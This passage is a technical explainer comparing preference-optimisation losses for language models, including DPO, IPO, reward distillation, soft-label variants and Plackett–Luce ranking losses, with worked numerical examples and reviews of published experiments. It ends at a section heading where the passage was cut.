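The gradient from a pair shrinks as the implicit reward gap h = βd grows, so under plain gradient descent h rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If two answers start equally likely and training stops at h = 5, then with β = 1 the loser ends with 0.7% of the pair's combined probability. With β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap d is 50, and the loser's odds are below one in 10²¹. A short run with a large β can therefore produce a reasonable policy, even though the loss has no reasonable optimum.

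Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that when each pair has only one label, the minimisers of DPO's loss don't depend on the reference policy. The reference can then influence the result only through early stopping, weight decay or some other limit on training. Relying on such limits undermines DPO's derivation, since DPO and the KL-regularised objective can then have different optima, as the paper also proves. In a test with three possible answers, the two methods gave nearly the same results without weight decay, but diverged as the researchers increased it.

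### A gap the policy can reach

IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the log-odds with the win rate itself. The name comes from this step, since the identity function leaves its input unchanged. The reward g(y) of an answer is its average win rate against answers from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards can never differ by more than 1. If τ is the strength of the KL penalty, playing the part of β, the optimal policy satisfies

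d = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / τ

for every pair of answers, with d the log-ratio of y minus that of y′.

A natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides, but computing g would require verdicts on each answer against many others. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the recorded verdict I (1 if y won, 0 if it lost) can replace g(y) − g(y′) without changing the optimum. The proof assumes that both answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. The verdict is a poor estimate of g(y) − g(y′) for any single pair, but the errors cancel when averaged over pairs.

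Each comparison then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With d now the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the two terms combine into one square:

½ (d − 1/τ)² + ½ d² = (d − 1/(2τ))² + constant

The IPO loss is therefore (d − 1/(2τ))², and its minimum is at the finite gap d = 1/(2τ). Training pushes the winner and loser apart when the gap is smaller than this and pulls them back together when it is larger, which DPO never does on a hard label.

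Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the data sample them equally often, and A always beats B. If a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, A's win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by τ gives 1/(2τ), which confirms the target. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, τ = 0.1 gives d = 5 and a probability of 99.3% for A. With τ = 0.5, d is 1 and A gets 73%. With τ = 10, A gets 51%, so the policy hardly moves from the reference.

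When judges disagree, a share p of the labels pulls d towards 1/(2τ) and the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ). The average loss has its minimum at

d = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

For the same two answers, the optimal probability of A is:

| Share of labels for A | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% | 99.3% |

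The last two rows differ little under IPO. That is helpful when unanimity is an accident of having few judges, and a loss of information when it is real. (Other losses, built for soft labels, take p as an input instead of waiting for repeated votes to reveal it.)

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the idea only on toy problems. With three answers and one preference label per pair (A over B, B over C and A over C), DPO converged to always answering A at every τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large.

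IPO's fixed target creates a conflict whenever a ranking is broken into all its pairs. At τ = 0.5, the labels "A beats B" and "B beats C" each set a target gap of 1, which puts A and C 2 apart. Adding the label "A beats C" sets a target of 1 for that gap too. No model can meet all three targets, and the best compromise shrinks the A–C gap to 1.33. Fisch and colleagues, who derive the general formula, object that further evidence for A over C should not bring the two closer.

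### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues give each pair its own target. They train a reward model on the comparisons, score every stored answer once, and fit the policy to the scores with the loss

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βd )²

This method is called reward-model distillation, or distilled DPO. The target gap between two responses is the difference in their scores divided by β. If the model scores A at 3, B at 2 and D at 0, then at β = 1 the target is 1 for A over B and 3 for A over D. IPO is the special case in which the winner of every pair scores 1 and the loser 0, with β = 2τ. Targets taken from scores are additive, so the target for A over B plus the target for B over D equals the target for A over D, and extra pairs cause no conflict.

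If the scores are finite and the training pairs cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective. The theorem does not require the Bradley–Terry model. But no real dataset covers every answer, and the finite targets depend on how the developers trained the reward model. A flexible reward model trained to convergence on unanimous labels would pass ever larger score gaps on to the policy. Distillation therefore moves the problem from the policy to the reward model, which developers can regularise separately.

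Because a single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also tried a "pessimistic" version that uses several. It matches the policy to whichever reward model fits it best and adds a reversed KL penalty, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Adding this penalty to ordinary DPO also makes the best gap finite, at least in their analysis of a single pair.

Their main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a small PaLM 2 model. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later graded the results. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. All the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO when that share was 50% or less, which was the harder condition because the oracle tended to score longer summaries higher. The ensemble generally did best in this condition. When the share was above 60%, distillation from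 a single reward model did best.

A finite optimum alone can't explain these gains, because IPO also has one and performed worse. DPO with only the reversed KL penalty brought no benefit over distillation. The ensemble's success also relied on knowing the bias in advance, since its five members came from subsets chosen to differ in their preference for length. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

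On dialogue data without an artificial bias, the advantage nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, while single-model distillation and DPO tied at 48.2%.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) argues from controlled experiments that an explicit model of preferences is a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round. Its method distils estimated preference probabilities into the policy, and has a tighter generalisation bound than hard-label DPO because the estimates vary less than single verdicts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*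 (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. Its method trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. The guarantee, proved for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, requires the data to cover one good policy rather than every policy that training might reach.

### Labels from a cheap annotator

The hard-label problem returns when a model supplies only verdicts, without scores. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) wanted to adapt models to groups whose preferences are expensive to collect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a language model's internal activations for at most 500 labelled pairs. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs for DPO, IPO and two other methods. The resulting models did better than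 models trained directly on the same labelled pairs.

The probe's labels were noisy. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they matched the recorded preference only 57–62% of the time, although human annotators agree only about 63% of the time on that dataset. Training still treated each label as certain. Galatolo and Beloucif report that the four methods differed substantially in their robustness to this noise.

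The form of the losses gives a reason to expect IPO to handle wrong labels better than DPO. A wrong label gives IPO a finite target gap of −1/(2τ). If 40% of labels are wrong and the policy averages over similar pairs, the target shrinks to a fifth of its size but keeps the right sign. DPO's target is also finite if the policy averages in this way, but if the policy is flexible enough to memorise each pair, a wrong label gives DPO an infinite target gap in the wrong direction. Label smoothing, which treats a hard label as slightly uncertain, would make this gap finite. Lowering the label from 100% to 90% would reduce its size to log(9)/β, or about 2.2/β.

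### What an offline loss regularises

DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, examine what regularises the policy during training instead, for IPO as well as DPO. Both losses have the form f(βd) for some convex function f, and near the start of training, where d is small,

f(βd) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βd + ½ f″(0) · β²d²

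The middle term rewards a wider gap, because f′(0) is negative. The last term is the regulariser, a penalty on d² averaged over the pairs in the dataset. For DPO the expansion is 0.69 − βd/2 + β²d²/8.

The KL penalty resembles this term in that its gradient equals that of a squared log-ratio penalty, but it is computed on answers sampled from the current policy. An offline loss is computed only on stored answers, so it can fail to penalise a large change in the policy on other answers.

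IPO's loss can be zero both for a policy close to the reference and for one far from it. Suppose the reference gives answers A and B 49.95% each and a third answer 0.1%, the data contain only the label "A beats B", and τ = 0.5. One policy moves A to about 73% and B to about 27%, and leaves the third answer at 0.1%. Another gives the third answer 99% and divides the remaining 1% between A and B in the same ratio. Both have d = 1, so IPO's loss is zero for both, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 6.8. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of a unique optimum requires the data to cover every answer that the reference can give. Without that coverage, the loss permits the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues saw under IPO.

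Convexity in d also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reduce the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues built an example in which the reference is a mixture of three bell curves and the policy is a shifted copy of it. The squared penalty had several local minima where gradient descent could stop, some of them far from zero shift.

In a summarisation task, the squared penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the policy stayed near the reference, with the penalty ranging from about 0.03 to 3 and the divergence from about 0.3 to 30. With a small β, the policy moved further away and the link weakened. Offline regularisation is therefore least reliable when the policy moves far from the reference, which is when it is most needed.

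The shape of f determines how training behaves far from the reference. DPO's logistic loss keeps widening the gap d, though its gradient shrinks as d grows. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − βd), used in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), has no gradient beyond d = 1/β, and IPO's squared loss reduces d when it exceeds its target. Tang and colleagues trained policies with six losses for up to 20,000 steps and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They found that the choice of loss made little difference to model quality, and that choosing β and the stopping point well mattered more. For every loss, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, and the peaks were similar in height and position. The squared loss peaked at β of about 1, and most of the others, including DPO's, at about 10.

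### Between the reference and the votes

IPO's τ controls how far the policy moves, even with hard labels. Hu and colleagues address the separate question of what the policy should move towards. They propose that, as the penalty weakens, it should approach the judges' distribution of preferences. If pairwise votes imply probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three answers, a weakly regularised policy should produce them with roughly those probabilities.

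They prove that IPO moves towards the single most preferred answer instead. With a uniform reference and equal sampling of the three answers, IPO's formula gives them probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the second answer's probability is below one in a million. In Hu and colleagues' simulation with a very weak penalty, DPO and IPO both ended on the top answer alone. IPO keeps the gaps between the answers' log-probabilities finite, but users would still see diversity collapse.

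No loss that depends only on a difference between the two answers' (transformed) probability ratios to the reference can meet their criterion. They also prove that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. For example, suppose the reference splits A and B by 70 to 30, exactly as the judges do. IPO at τ = 0.5 moves A to 78%, and DPO at β = 1 moves it to 84%. This happens because the gap d is zero at the reference whatever the votes are, and the loss falls as soon as d moves in the majority's direction.

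Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A developer who wants the best single answer to a factual question has little reason to match the share of people who prefer a worse one. The objection is serious for matters of taste and for questions on which people legitimately disagree. Hu and colleagues themselves say the priority depends on the application.

Their remedy compares the policy's own probabilities and adds an explicit penalty of strength λ:

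log( 1 + π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x) ) + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

On the 70–30 example, both terms are minimised at 70–30, so the policy doesn't change. With a hard label between two equally likely answers, the optimum is still finite, and gives the winner a probability of 75% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 0.1. The penalty also uses unlabelled samples from the reference, so it limits how far the policy moves from the reference on answers outside the comparisons. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a family of losses and reports higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

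### When the policy supplies its own comparisons

IPO's reward is a win rate, so it depends on the opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed way of sampling opponents guarantees the highest probability to an answer that beats every other. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 99%. If all three appear equally often as opponents, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 66%. At τ = 0.1, IPO then makes B almost five times as likely as A. A different sampling distribution would put A first, but finding it requires knowing the preferences. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which they don't in this example, IPO ranks the answers correctly however opponents are sampled.

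Sampling also affects how concentrated the policy becomes. For example, suppose one good answer is preferred to another by 70 to 30, and many poor answers lose equally often to both. If 90% of sampled answers are poor, the good answers' win rates differ by 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 the first is 1.2 times as likely as the second. If 90% are good, split equally between the two, the difference is 0.18 and the first is 6 times as likely. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. A developer who collects comparisons from an already improved model can therefore get a narrower policy at the same τ.

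Many developers train in repeated rounds, and some also reset the reference to the latest policy each time. IPO's finite target then limits the gap between responses only within a single round, and the gaps add up across rounds, as they do when PPO-style training resets its reference. If A always beats B, five rounds at τ = 0.5 raise A's probability from 50% to 99.3%, and further rounds move it closer to 100%.

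Chen and colleagues analyse a broader process in which each new policy partly determines the next round's samples and reference. If updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy, the process can collapse towards a single answer when preferences are consistently ordered. When preferences form a cycle, it can keep oscillating. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings for the sampling mix and reference updates that guarantee convergence.

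## Soft preference labels and geometric averaging

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives every hard label the same finite target, whether the verdict was close or obvious. A soft label p, the estimated probability that judges prefer one answer to another, can set a different target for each pair. Developers can estimate p from votes, from ratings, or from the confidence of a model acting as judge. The two main ways to put p into the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) act identically at the start of training, but only one has a finite optimum.

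### Two losses for a 70% vote

Let A be the answer that the majority prefers, so that p is at least 0.5, and let h be the implicit reward gap between A and B. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 with one fixed p for all pairs, mixes the DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label:

−p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h)

This is the loss for training reward models on graded labels, with h in place of the score difference. Its slope is σ(h) − p, so a training step widens the gap with weight p − σ(h). This weight is zero at h = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for a 70% label. For larger h the weight is negative, and training narrows the gap.

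Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, average the two answers' probabilities instead of the two losses. They replace π(A) with π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and π(B) with π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. They do the same for the reference policy and ignore the normalising constants. If a and b are the log-ratios of A and B, the new log-ratio gap is

[ pa + (1 − p)b ] − [ (1 − p)a + pb ] = (2p − 1)(a − b)

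The loss becomes −log σ((2p − 1)h), and its weight is (2p − 1) · σ(−(2p − 1)h). For a 70% label, 2p − 1 is 0.4, and the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 2 | Weight at h = 5 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, label rounded to 100% | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.007 | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.29 | h = 0.85 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.048 | Infinite |

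For a pair with p above 0.5, geometric averaging is equivalent to DPO with β replaced by (2p − 1)β. Its weight is still positive at every h, so it has no finite optimum, and the degenerate optimum of hard labels remains.

When the label is exactly 50%, the pair has no effect on training under geometric averaging, while conservative DPO pulls h back to zero, which restores the reference policy's odds between the answers. Furuta and colleagues consider these updates unnecessary, but the updates stop other training data from shifting the odds between two equally good answers.

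Using a smaller β for doubtful pairs can give them a wider gap than certain pairs after long training. Suppose a pair trains alone and the gap h rises at a rate equal to the pair's weight. After 1,000 units of time, h is 6.9 for a hard label and 12.6 for a 70% label under geometric averaging. Real runs are shorter and share parameters across pairs, so this reversal may never appear in practice.

Geometric averaging has a finite optimum when labels contradict each other. Suppose the policy must treat two similar pairs alike, and one has a 70% label for A and the other a 60% label for B. Average support for A is 55%, and conservative DPO settles at the gap that matches this average, h = 0.20. Geometric averaging settles at about h = 2.1, which corresponds to 89% support for A.

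Conservative DPO has the same optimum as the KL-regularised objective if the labels are true Bradley–Terry probabilities and the pairs cover every answer. But that optimum can still put nearly all the probability on one answer. At β = 0.1, a 70% label implies a log-ratio gap of 8.5, so two answers that start equally likely end at 99.98% and 0.02%. Like IPO's loss, conservative DPO's loss permits likelihood displacement.

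### Results with simulated votes

Furuta and colleagues had no human vote shares, so they took soft labels from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and used them to train the smaller PaLM 2-XS. For each label, they showed PaLM 2-L two answers, took the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)" as the better answer, and averaged over both orders of the answers.

On standard datasets, most of these labels were close to 50% or 100%. To get more labels in between, the team paired each dataset's preferred answer with a new answer from PaLM 2-L. The prompts came from Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Plasma Plan, which asks for the steps towards everyday goals such as seeing a film. Plasma Plan also had two further versions, "Skewed", which dropped labels of 80% or more, and "Stairs", which had more low-confidence labels.

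The table gives the share of prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained policy's answer to GPT-4's:

| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpfulness | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmlessness | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
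| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 24.5% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

Geometric averaging came first on all six datasets, and conservative DPO did badly on the three planning sets. But these figures count a 51% verdict as a full win. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead gives Plasma Plan scores of 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for conservative DPO and 55.9% for geometric averaging. This reduces geometric averaging's lead over DPO from 6.2 points to 1.6, and conservative DPO's deficit relative to DPO from 30.5 points to 8.9.

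On the datasets' original pairs, conservative DPO also scored higher than DPO against the preferred answers for summaries (65.8% versus 63.0%) and harmlessness (77.8% versus 76.1%), but lower for helpfulness (84.8% versus 86.2%).

Applying geometric averaging to IPO multiplies its loss by (2p − 1)² but leaves its finite target the same for every p, whereas the soft form of IPO scales the target itself. Geometric IPO had the highest win rate of any method against GPT-4 on harmlessness, 51.9%, but only 31.8% on Plasma Plan, so whether a loss has a finite optimum doesn't determine its win rate.

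### The "objective mismatch"

Furuta and colleagues attribute conservative DPO's poor results to an "objective mismatch" between predicting preferences and generating text. Their first evidence is a toy problem with 100 possible actions, whose reward rises linearly from the first to the last. They drew 500,000 training examples from two clusters, around actions 20 and 70, and labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. They then fitted a reward with each loss and computed the policy as the data distribution times exp(reward). With conservative DPO, the most likely action was in the low-reward cluster, whereas DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to the high-reward cluster.

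The language models showed a similar split. DPO classified 94.0% of preferences correctly on pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6% when the pairs included GPT-4's plans and 66.3% when they included GPT-3.5's. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average, but the judge rated its plans lowest.

The toy result follows from the KL-regularised objective. The data distribution acts as the reference policy with β = 1, and conservative DPO recovers the reward accurately, so its policy is close to the exact optimum. That optimum can still favour an answer that most judges reject. Suppose the reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%, and 70% of judges prefer A. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives A 37%, so greedy decoding, which outputs the most likely response, always returns B. At β = 0.3 the same label gives A 81%. Greedy decoding, which Furuta and colleagues used throughout, is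 mismatched with a strong KL penalty, and a smaller β can remove the mismatch while keeping the optimum finite.

The main experiments did not test that remedy. On Plasma Plan, the team compared values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 worked best for DPO and 0.3 for geometric averaging. They used DPO's value of 0.1 for conservative DPO. The gradient also contains a factor of β, so the initial gradient weight on a 70% label was 0.02 for conservative DPO, 0.05 for DPO and 0.06 for geometric averaging. An optimiser that normalises gradients would cancel some of this difference. Each setting had a single training run, so the reported statistical significance can't account for variation between runs.

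PaLM 2-L produced the labels, wrote one answer in each new training pair, and judged the results. Its ratings also determined which checkpoint was kept. The win rates therefore measure how well each policy learned PaLM 2-L's preferences. People agreed with its choices 81.3% of the time when comparing plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about small differences between the trained policies.

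Length may also have influenced the judge. In the paper's example about gathering dirty laundry, conservative DPO's plan has three steps, DPO's has six and geometric averaging's has seven. The judge was instructed to look for complete and informative plans, and the paper doesn't report win rates corrected for length.

DPO strongly reduced the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, and geometric averaging limited the growth of the gap between them. Furuta and colleagues do not consider the falling probability of preferred answers a fault in open-ended tasks, where they think the policy must move beyond the data to improve. In Razin and colleagues' terms, they are assuming that the likelihood displacement is benign.

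### Margin matching: the same loss, a better result

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, reached a different verdict with the same loss. They compute the soft label for each pair from the rating gap m,

p = σ(γm)

and train with conservative DPO's loss. The optimal implicit reward gap is then γm, so a pair with twice the rating gap gets twice the target. (Other methods keep a hard label and use the rating gap as an offset inside the loss.)

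On MT-bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model obtained these results:

| Training | GPT-4 ratings (UltraFeedback) | Reddit votes (SHP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Margin matching | 7.53 | 7.23 |

DPO made the model worse on Reddit votes, where many pairs differ by only a few points. Removing pairs with small differences raised DPO's score to 7.08, still below that of margin matching. On UltraFeedback, giving every pair the same label of 90% or 80% lowered the score to 7.12, so the gain there depended on matching each label to its pair.

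Margin matching also limited over-training. In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit reward gaps rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while margin matching's gaps stayed moderate and its score improved. Margin matching's calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy, was 0.10, compared with 0.20 for DPO.

The most likely reason for the disagreement with Furuta and colleagues is that conservative DPO's optimum was much further from the reference policy in Kim and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.01, so a 70% label has a target log-ratio gap of 85, ten times the target at Furuta and colleagues' β of 0.1. Kim and colleagues also tuned γ. At the 1.1 they chose for the larger models on UltraFeedback, a rating gap of 1 gives a label of 75% and a gap of 3 gives 96%. Furuta and colleagues used PaLM 2-L's probabilities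 in the loss without scaling them, and many of those probabilities were moderate on the planning data.

The data and tests also differed, and neither paper compares geometric averaging with a conservative DPO whose β and label scale have both been tuned. Kim and colleagues picked checkpoints by their MT-bench scores, which inflates every method's results. GPT-4 was both labeller and judge for UltraFeedback, but not for the Reddit votes, where the gain was larger.

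### Weighting pairs by confidence

A simpler use of the factor 2p − 1 is to multiply the whole DPO loss by it:

−(2p − 1) · log σ(h)

For a 70% label, the weight is again 0.2 at h = 0, but it drops to 0.048 at h = 2. In the simple model of a pair trained alone, h reaches 6.0 after 1,000 units of time, just under the 6.9 reached with a hard label. Unlike geometric averaging, this version keeps the gap smaller for pairs with uncertain labels than for pairs with hard labels, but the gap that minimises its loss is still infinite.

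Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a model of 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human preferences, then used it to label the remaining pairs, with its confidence as p. They used these labels to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with confidence weighting. A separate reward model rated the trained policy above its starting point on 70.6% of prompts, averaged over four datasets, compared with 65.1% for DPO on all the human labels.

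The small models' labels did better, which is surprising because these models agreed with human labels only 63–69% of the time. But each policy began with supervised fine-tuning on the answers its own labeller had chosen, so the methods were measured against different starting points. Afzali and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

Their comparison of weights is cleaner. Across three datasets, weighting by 2p − 1 averaged 72.7%, while weighting by p averaged 69.4%. Because p never falls below 0.5, weighting by p gives near-ties at least half the influence of pairs whose preference is certain.

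*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) infers preference strength from hard labels alone. It treats β as a random variable, learns its distribution during training, and averages σ(βd) over that distribution before taking the logarithm. The average reaches 1 only at an infinite gap, so the degenerate optimum remains. Because the whole dataset shares one distribution, the method also cannot identify a particular pair as close.

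On PRISM, whose annotators were chosen to be diverse, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with a log-normal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-normal version raised the win rate by about 2 points, but the gamma version lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2%. DPO's β stayed at 0.1 throughout, so part of the gain on PRISM could come from learning a better average β.

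### Softening the policy instead of the label

Soft preference optimisation takes its name from the softmax function, not from soft labels. Sharifnassab, Ghiassian and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Preference Optimization*, remove the reference policy from the preference loss:

−(1/α) · log( π(A|x)^α / (π(A|x)^α + π(B|x)^α) )

They prove that this loss has a unique optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every pair of answers. At that optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r/α). If 70% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, the policy gives A a probability of 70% at α = 1 and 99.98% at α = 0.1. A developer can therefore use α to control how concentrated the policy becomes, even without a KL penalty.

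The full method adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples, so the penalty also covers answers outside the comparisons. This requires the policy to generate text during training, although Sharifnassab and colleagues report negligible overhead when it does so only intermittently.

When a label is hard, the KL penalty does not always stop the policy from dropping the losing answer entirely. Suppose A always beats B, the only other answer, and B's probability q is tiny. Removing B lowers the preference loss by about q^α/α and raises a KL penalty of strength 1 by about q · log(1/q). If α is below 1, the drop in loss is larger than the rise in the penalty for small enough q, so a policy that never answers B is at least a local optimum. At α = 1 the rise in the penalty is larger, so the policy keeps B, and if the two answers start equally likely, A ends at 78% and B at 22%. Hu and colleagues'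 reversed penalty would keep B's probability above zero at any α, because the penalty is infinite when that probability is zero.

Sharifnassab and colleagues tested soft preference optimisation on a 110-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using about 100,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled for suitability to older readers. Its best win rate against the starting model was 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for DPO and 68.4% for IPO. With longer training, DPO and IPO both fell below 30%, while soft preference optimisation stayed around 50%. IPO declined despite its finite target gap, which suggests that soft preference optimisation held up better because it penalises changes across the whole output distribution. The model is too small to show whether this holds at ordinary sizes.

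### Votes from people

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, compute soft labels from human vote counts. If A has v_A votes and B has v_B, the label is

p = (v_A + c) / (v_A + v_B + 2c)

where the constant c expresses a prior belief that the answers are equally good. Conservative DPO's optimum is then h = log((v_A + c)/(v_B + c)), which is finite even for a unanimous vote. At c = 1, a single vote for A gives a label of 67%, three votes to none give 80%, and 101 votes to 9 give 91%. A small unanimous sample no longer looks certain.

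The experiments used SHP's Reddit votes as training data, and a language model compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. On prompts like the training data, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model won 42.1% of comparisons after DPO and 51.8% after training with vote-based labels. Training with a fixed label of 70% for every pair gave 48.4%, so general smoothing accounts for most of the gain. The remaining 3.4 points are not much larger than the standard deviation of about 2.2 points on each figure. With a smaller Pythia model, the win rates were almost equal, at 53.4% for vote-based labels and 52.9% for DPO.

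Reddit readers vote on each comment separately, so 101 votes to 9 does not measure how many readers prefer one answer to the other. Data in which several people judge the same pair would be a better test, but developers have often published only the combined results. HelpSteer2, for example, at first included only its annotators' mean scores and added their individual judgements later, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts such judgements into soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, but uses them to train reward models.

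The closest test of direct policy training is in *RE-PO* (2025), which uses the MultiPref dataset, whose training split has 227 identified annotators. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability while training the policy. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, this method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 41.1% with Llama-3-8B and 31.8% with Mistral-7B, compared with 36.7% and 28.8% for ordinary DPO. These gains support accounting for disagreement among annotators, but the experiment did not compare conservative DPO with geometric averaging, and Furuta and colleagues left human votes to future work.

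Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate each annotator's reliability. They choose the most probable winner, drop likely ties, and multiply the DPO loss by

½ · (1 + tanh(s/λ))

where s runs from 0 for an evenly split vote to 1 for a unanimous one, and λ sets how quickly the weight rises. They report better results than standard methods. But the weight is never below 0.5, so a unanimous vote counts at most twice as much as a three-to-two vote, and Afzali and colleagues' comparison suggests that a weight falling to zero would work better.

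Reliability estimates also assume that each pair has one true preference. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer B, their votes look like errors. The method of Huang, Zong and colleagues then gives the pair a hard label for A at reduced weight, and the loss is still lowest when B's probability is zero.

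## Ranked lists, from Plackett–Luce DPO to ranked divergences

A soft label measures how strongly judges prefer one answer to another. A ranking covers more answers but gives only their order, so every comparison in it is a hard label. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs to fit a reward model, but a policy can also learn directly from the whole ordered list. Most losses that do this have the same degenerate optimum as direct preference optimisation (DPO), and that optimum can involve more answers when the list is longer.

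### The Plackett–Luce loss

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of K answers is K − 1 successive choices of the best remaining answer, and a judge picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(reward). In an appendix to their DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues replace the rewards with implicit rewards. If s_i is the implicit reward of the answer at rank i (β times its log-ratio), the loss for one ranking is

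−Σ log( exp(s_i) / ( exp(s_i) + exp(s_(i+1)) + … + exp(s_K) ) )

where i runs from 1 to K − 1. The incomputable normaliser Z(x) multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so it cancels as it does for pairs. With two answers, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The best answer is chosen first with probability 0.665, and the second-best is chosen next with probability 0.731, so the ranking from best to worst has probability 0.486. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities (0.731, 0.731 and 0.881) gives 0.471. This second calculation treats the comparisons as independent, so it assigns 13% of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain.

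The Plackett–Luce loss has no finite optimum for a hard ranking. Implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give a loss of 0.72, doubling them to 2, 0 and −2 cuts it to 0.27, and wider gaps bring it ever closer to zero. For the four blue-sky answers, the single label "A beats D" drives only D's probability to zero. The full ranking A, B, C, D also drives the probabilities of B and C to zero, although B is a correct answer in clumsy wording. Disagreement between judges prevents this only for the answers whose order they dispute. If two judges rank the answers A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D, the optimal implicit reward gap between A and B is 0.69, but the probabilities of C and D still go to zero.

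At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, the loss also lowers the last answer's reward faster than it raises the first's. Its negative gradient with respect to the four rewards is +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. Summing the DPO losses of all six pairs would give symmetrical values of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Neither loss fixes the overall level of the implicit rewards, so both permit likelihood displacement.

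### What splitting a ranking into pairs loses

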